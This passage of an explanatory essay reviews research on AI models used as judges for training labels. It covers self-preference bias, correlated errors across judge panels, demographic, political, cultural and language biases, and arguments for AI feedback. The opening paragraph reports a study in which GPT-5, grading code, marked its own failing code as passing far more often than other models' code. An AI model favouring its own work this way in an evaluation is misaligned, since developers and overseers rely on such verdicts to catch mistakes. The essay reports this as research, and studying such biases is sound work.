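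Clear criteria don't fully stop a model from favouring its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used programming tasks where running the code shows whether it passes each test. When code failed a test, OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written the code as if an unrelated model had. These mistakes were rare, since GPT-5 was right about 97% of the time overall. They probably occurred where GPT-5 had misunderstood a problem both when writing the code and when checking it. On a simpler test of following instructions, its bias towards its own output wasn't statistically significant.

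*Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges also tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families, after accounting for quality. One small Llama model instead underrated its own answers.

When an AI judge compares two answers, both often come from the same model, so a bias toward that model can't decide which one wins. The greater danger is that the judge overlooks the same mistakes the model does and repeatedly rewards them. A judge from another model family would help, provided it doesn't make those mistakes too.

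### One judge and millions of labels

A human rater with unusual tastes affects only the comparisons they judge, and other raters may lean the other way. But if a single AI judge labels the whole dataset, it can apply the same bias throughout.

Suppose AI judges' leanings vary as much as the raters' did in the earlier example of blunt and gentle answers, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and a developer uses one whose leaning is typical:

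| Source of the labels | Typical error | Odds of the favoured answer multiplied by (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 raters | 0.5 points | 1.2 |
| 20 raters | 3.4 points | 3.9 |
| 32 AI judges worth two independent votes | 10.6 points | about 74 |
| One AI judge | 15 points | about 490 |

Real judges may have smaller leanings than this. But buying more labels from one judge won't reduce whatever leaning it has.

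The third row draws on Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, who gave 32 models three language-reasoning tasks that many people had also labelled. The models made so many of the same mistakes that their verdicts were worth only about two independent votes. Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel reproduced the range of human answers:

equivalent number of people = J / E

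E is the average squared difference between the panel's distribution of answers and the human distribution. J is the difference expected if one randomly chosen person answered each question instead of the panel. With m people, the expected difference falls to J/m, so J/E is the number of people who would do as well as the panel. The panel of 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people, depending on the task. The researchers estimated that adding any number of similar models would never raise that figure above 4.0.

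Choosing less similar judges works better than choosing only the strongest ones. Replacing up to two of the strongest models in a small panel with weaker but less similar ones increased a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%. It also raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the strongest models often made the same mistakes.

### Whose opinions AI judges match

AI judges tend to agree slightly more with White people than with others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, and found that their judgments tended to match those of White, college-educated annotators. Telling a chatbot-style judge to answer as a member of another group made little difference on average.

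AI models may agree with different demographic groups at similar rates. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that the chance of a model agreeing with an annotator stayed between 46% and 55% across groups. Models agreed more with White annotators, although some of the differences weren't statistically significant. They agreed more with college-educated annotators about politeness but less about offensiveness.

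*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had 32 models decide US Supreme Court cases and compared their votes with those of 15 justices. Every model voted to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. A model asked to act as a Supreme Court justice may not show the same leaning when it compares chatbot answers.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested models as judges more directly, using three models with different political leanings. On a scale where positive numbers mean left-wing, they gave a left-leaning answer an average of 50.1, a right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one 15.5. Such judges would not necessarily push a chatbot to the left, because a developer who rewarded scores near zero would favour answers slightly to the right of the balanced one. The test also included only one balanced answer, which may itself have leaned left.

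AI judges also adapt too little to differences between countries. Ayad and colleagues compared four AI judges with the majority view in each of their 12 countries and found that the judges' verdicts varied less from country to country than people's did. The best judge's chance-corrected agreement with the human majorities was 0.63. Judges did better where people agreed more with each other, as in Nigeria. Agreement among people was 0.54 there, 0.30 in the Philippines and only 0.13 in India, so no single verdict could have represented the Indian participants well. All the texts were in English.

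Results within Africa vary too. Besides the Luo and Kikuyu results, *Toward Cultural Alignment* reports that AI judges' scores followed those of Hausa speakers from Nigeria fairly closely, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.80. No judge's scores had a statistically significant correlation with those of South Africa's Xhosa community. Judges rated stories about Mozambique's Changana community 35 to 45 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than its members did. A judge that overrates every story by the same amount can still pick the better of two, but a developer who used it to keep every story above a fixed score would keep many poor ones.

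Language adds another source of error. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether AI judges reached the same verdicts in English and in other languages. On a reading task, agreement between English and Spanish or German was 0.30 to 0.61 after correcting for chance. On maths problems in Telugu, a major Indian language, one Llama judge scored 0.002, no better than chance. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) had judges decide whether a model had complied with a request or refused it. The judges matched human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but did worse in Igbo, spoken in Nigeria.

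Both studies used models from 2024 or early 2025. Newer ones may do better, but researchers rarely check whether they do. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 language-technology papers that mentioned AI judges. Only 33 of them used AI judges in multilingual or low-resource settings, usually with a single judge. There seem to be no comparable results for Tagalog and other Philippine languages.

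### Do AI labels vary less, and can people restore the variation?

A single AI judge's scores usually vary less than those of a group of people, but not always. In *The Alternative Annotator Test*, people used the whole scale to rate summaries for coherence, while a Mistral model gave 99% of them a 4 or 5. On fluency, people gave almost everything a 5, and Llama's scores were more spread out. A model with widely spread scores may still not reflect the range of human opinion.

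Different models disagree more about texts that divide people, according to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. A developer could have several models judge each item and send the ones they disagree on to human raters. This would cheaply recover some of the variation in human judgments, but it would miss cases where the models agree with each other but not with people.

Adding some human labels to an AI judge's labels only partly corrects the judge's bias. Suppose 68% of human raters prefer the cautious answer about lending money to a cousin, but the judge chooses it 95% of the time. If people supply a fifth of the labels and the judge supplies the rest, about 90% of the labels will still favor the cautious answer. The developer would do better to use the human labels to measure the judge's bias and correct for it.

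The human labels also have to be independent of the model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) warns that people who see these suggestions are likely to adopt them. In one category, "Health Education and Support", GPT-4's labels matched the crowd's poorly, scoring 0.2 out of 1. When annotators were shown GPT-4's suggestions, their labels moved towards its interpretation. The annotators also agreed with each other more, which a developer could mistake for better data.

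### The case for AI feedback

Many of these problems have human equivalents that are harder to measure. A developer can test an AI judge on thousands of pairs of answers in both orders, then change one principle and repeat the test, but it can't ask last year's raters to repeat their work in the same state of mind. Norman and colleagues cite research which found that models set to minimise randomness repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time, while participants in PRISM sometimes gave identical chatbot answers very different scores.

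Stronger AI judges also make fewer mistakes. On questions with objectively correct answers, Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B agreed with the reference label about 65% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 96%. A developer can replace a weak judge and redo all its labels, which would be too expensive with human labelers. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends AI feedback mainly for well-defined tasks like these, and human feedback where values or subtle context matter.

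Anyone can read Claude's constitution and object to a passage, while most developers keep their raters' guidelines secret. But the published text doesn't show how an AI judge applies it, so outsiders would also need the judge's prompts and a sample of its verdicts to check that Anthropic follows the document.

AI feedback can also reduce how much harmful material people read, since AI can do much of the safety labelling and content moderation that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk connect with psychological strain. But Anthropic's 2022 method still relied on people to write prompts that provoked bad behaviour, and someone has to check the AI's judgements of the worst material. Workers who no longer have to read this material may also lose the income from that work.
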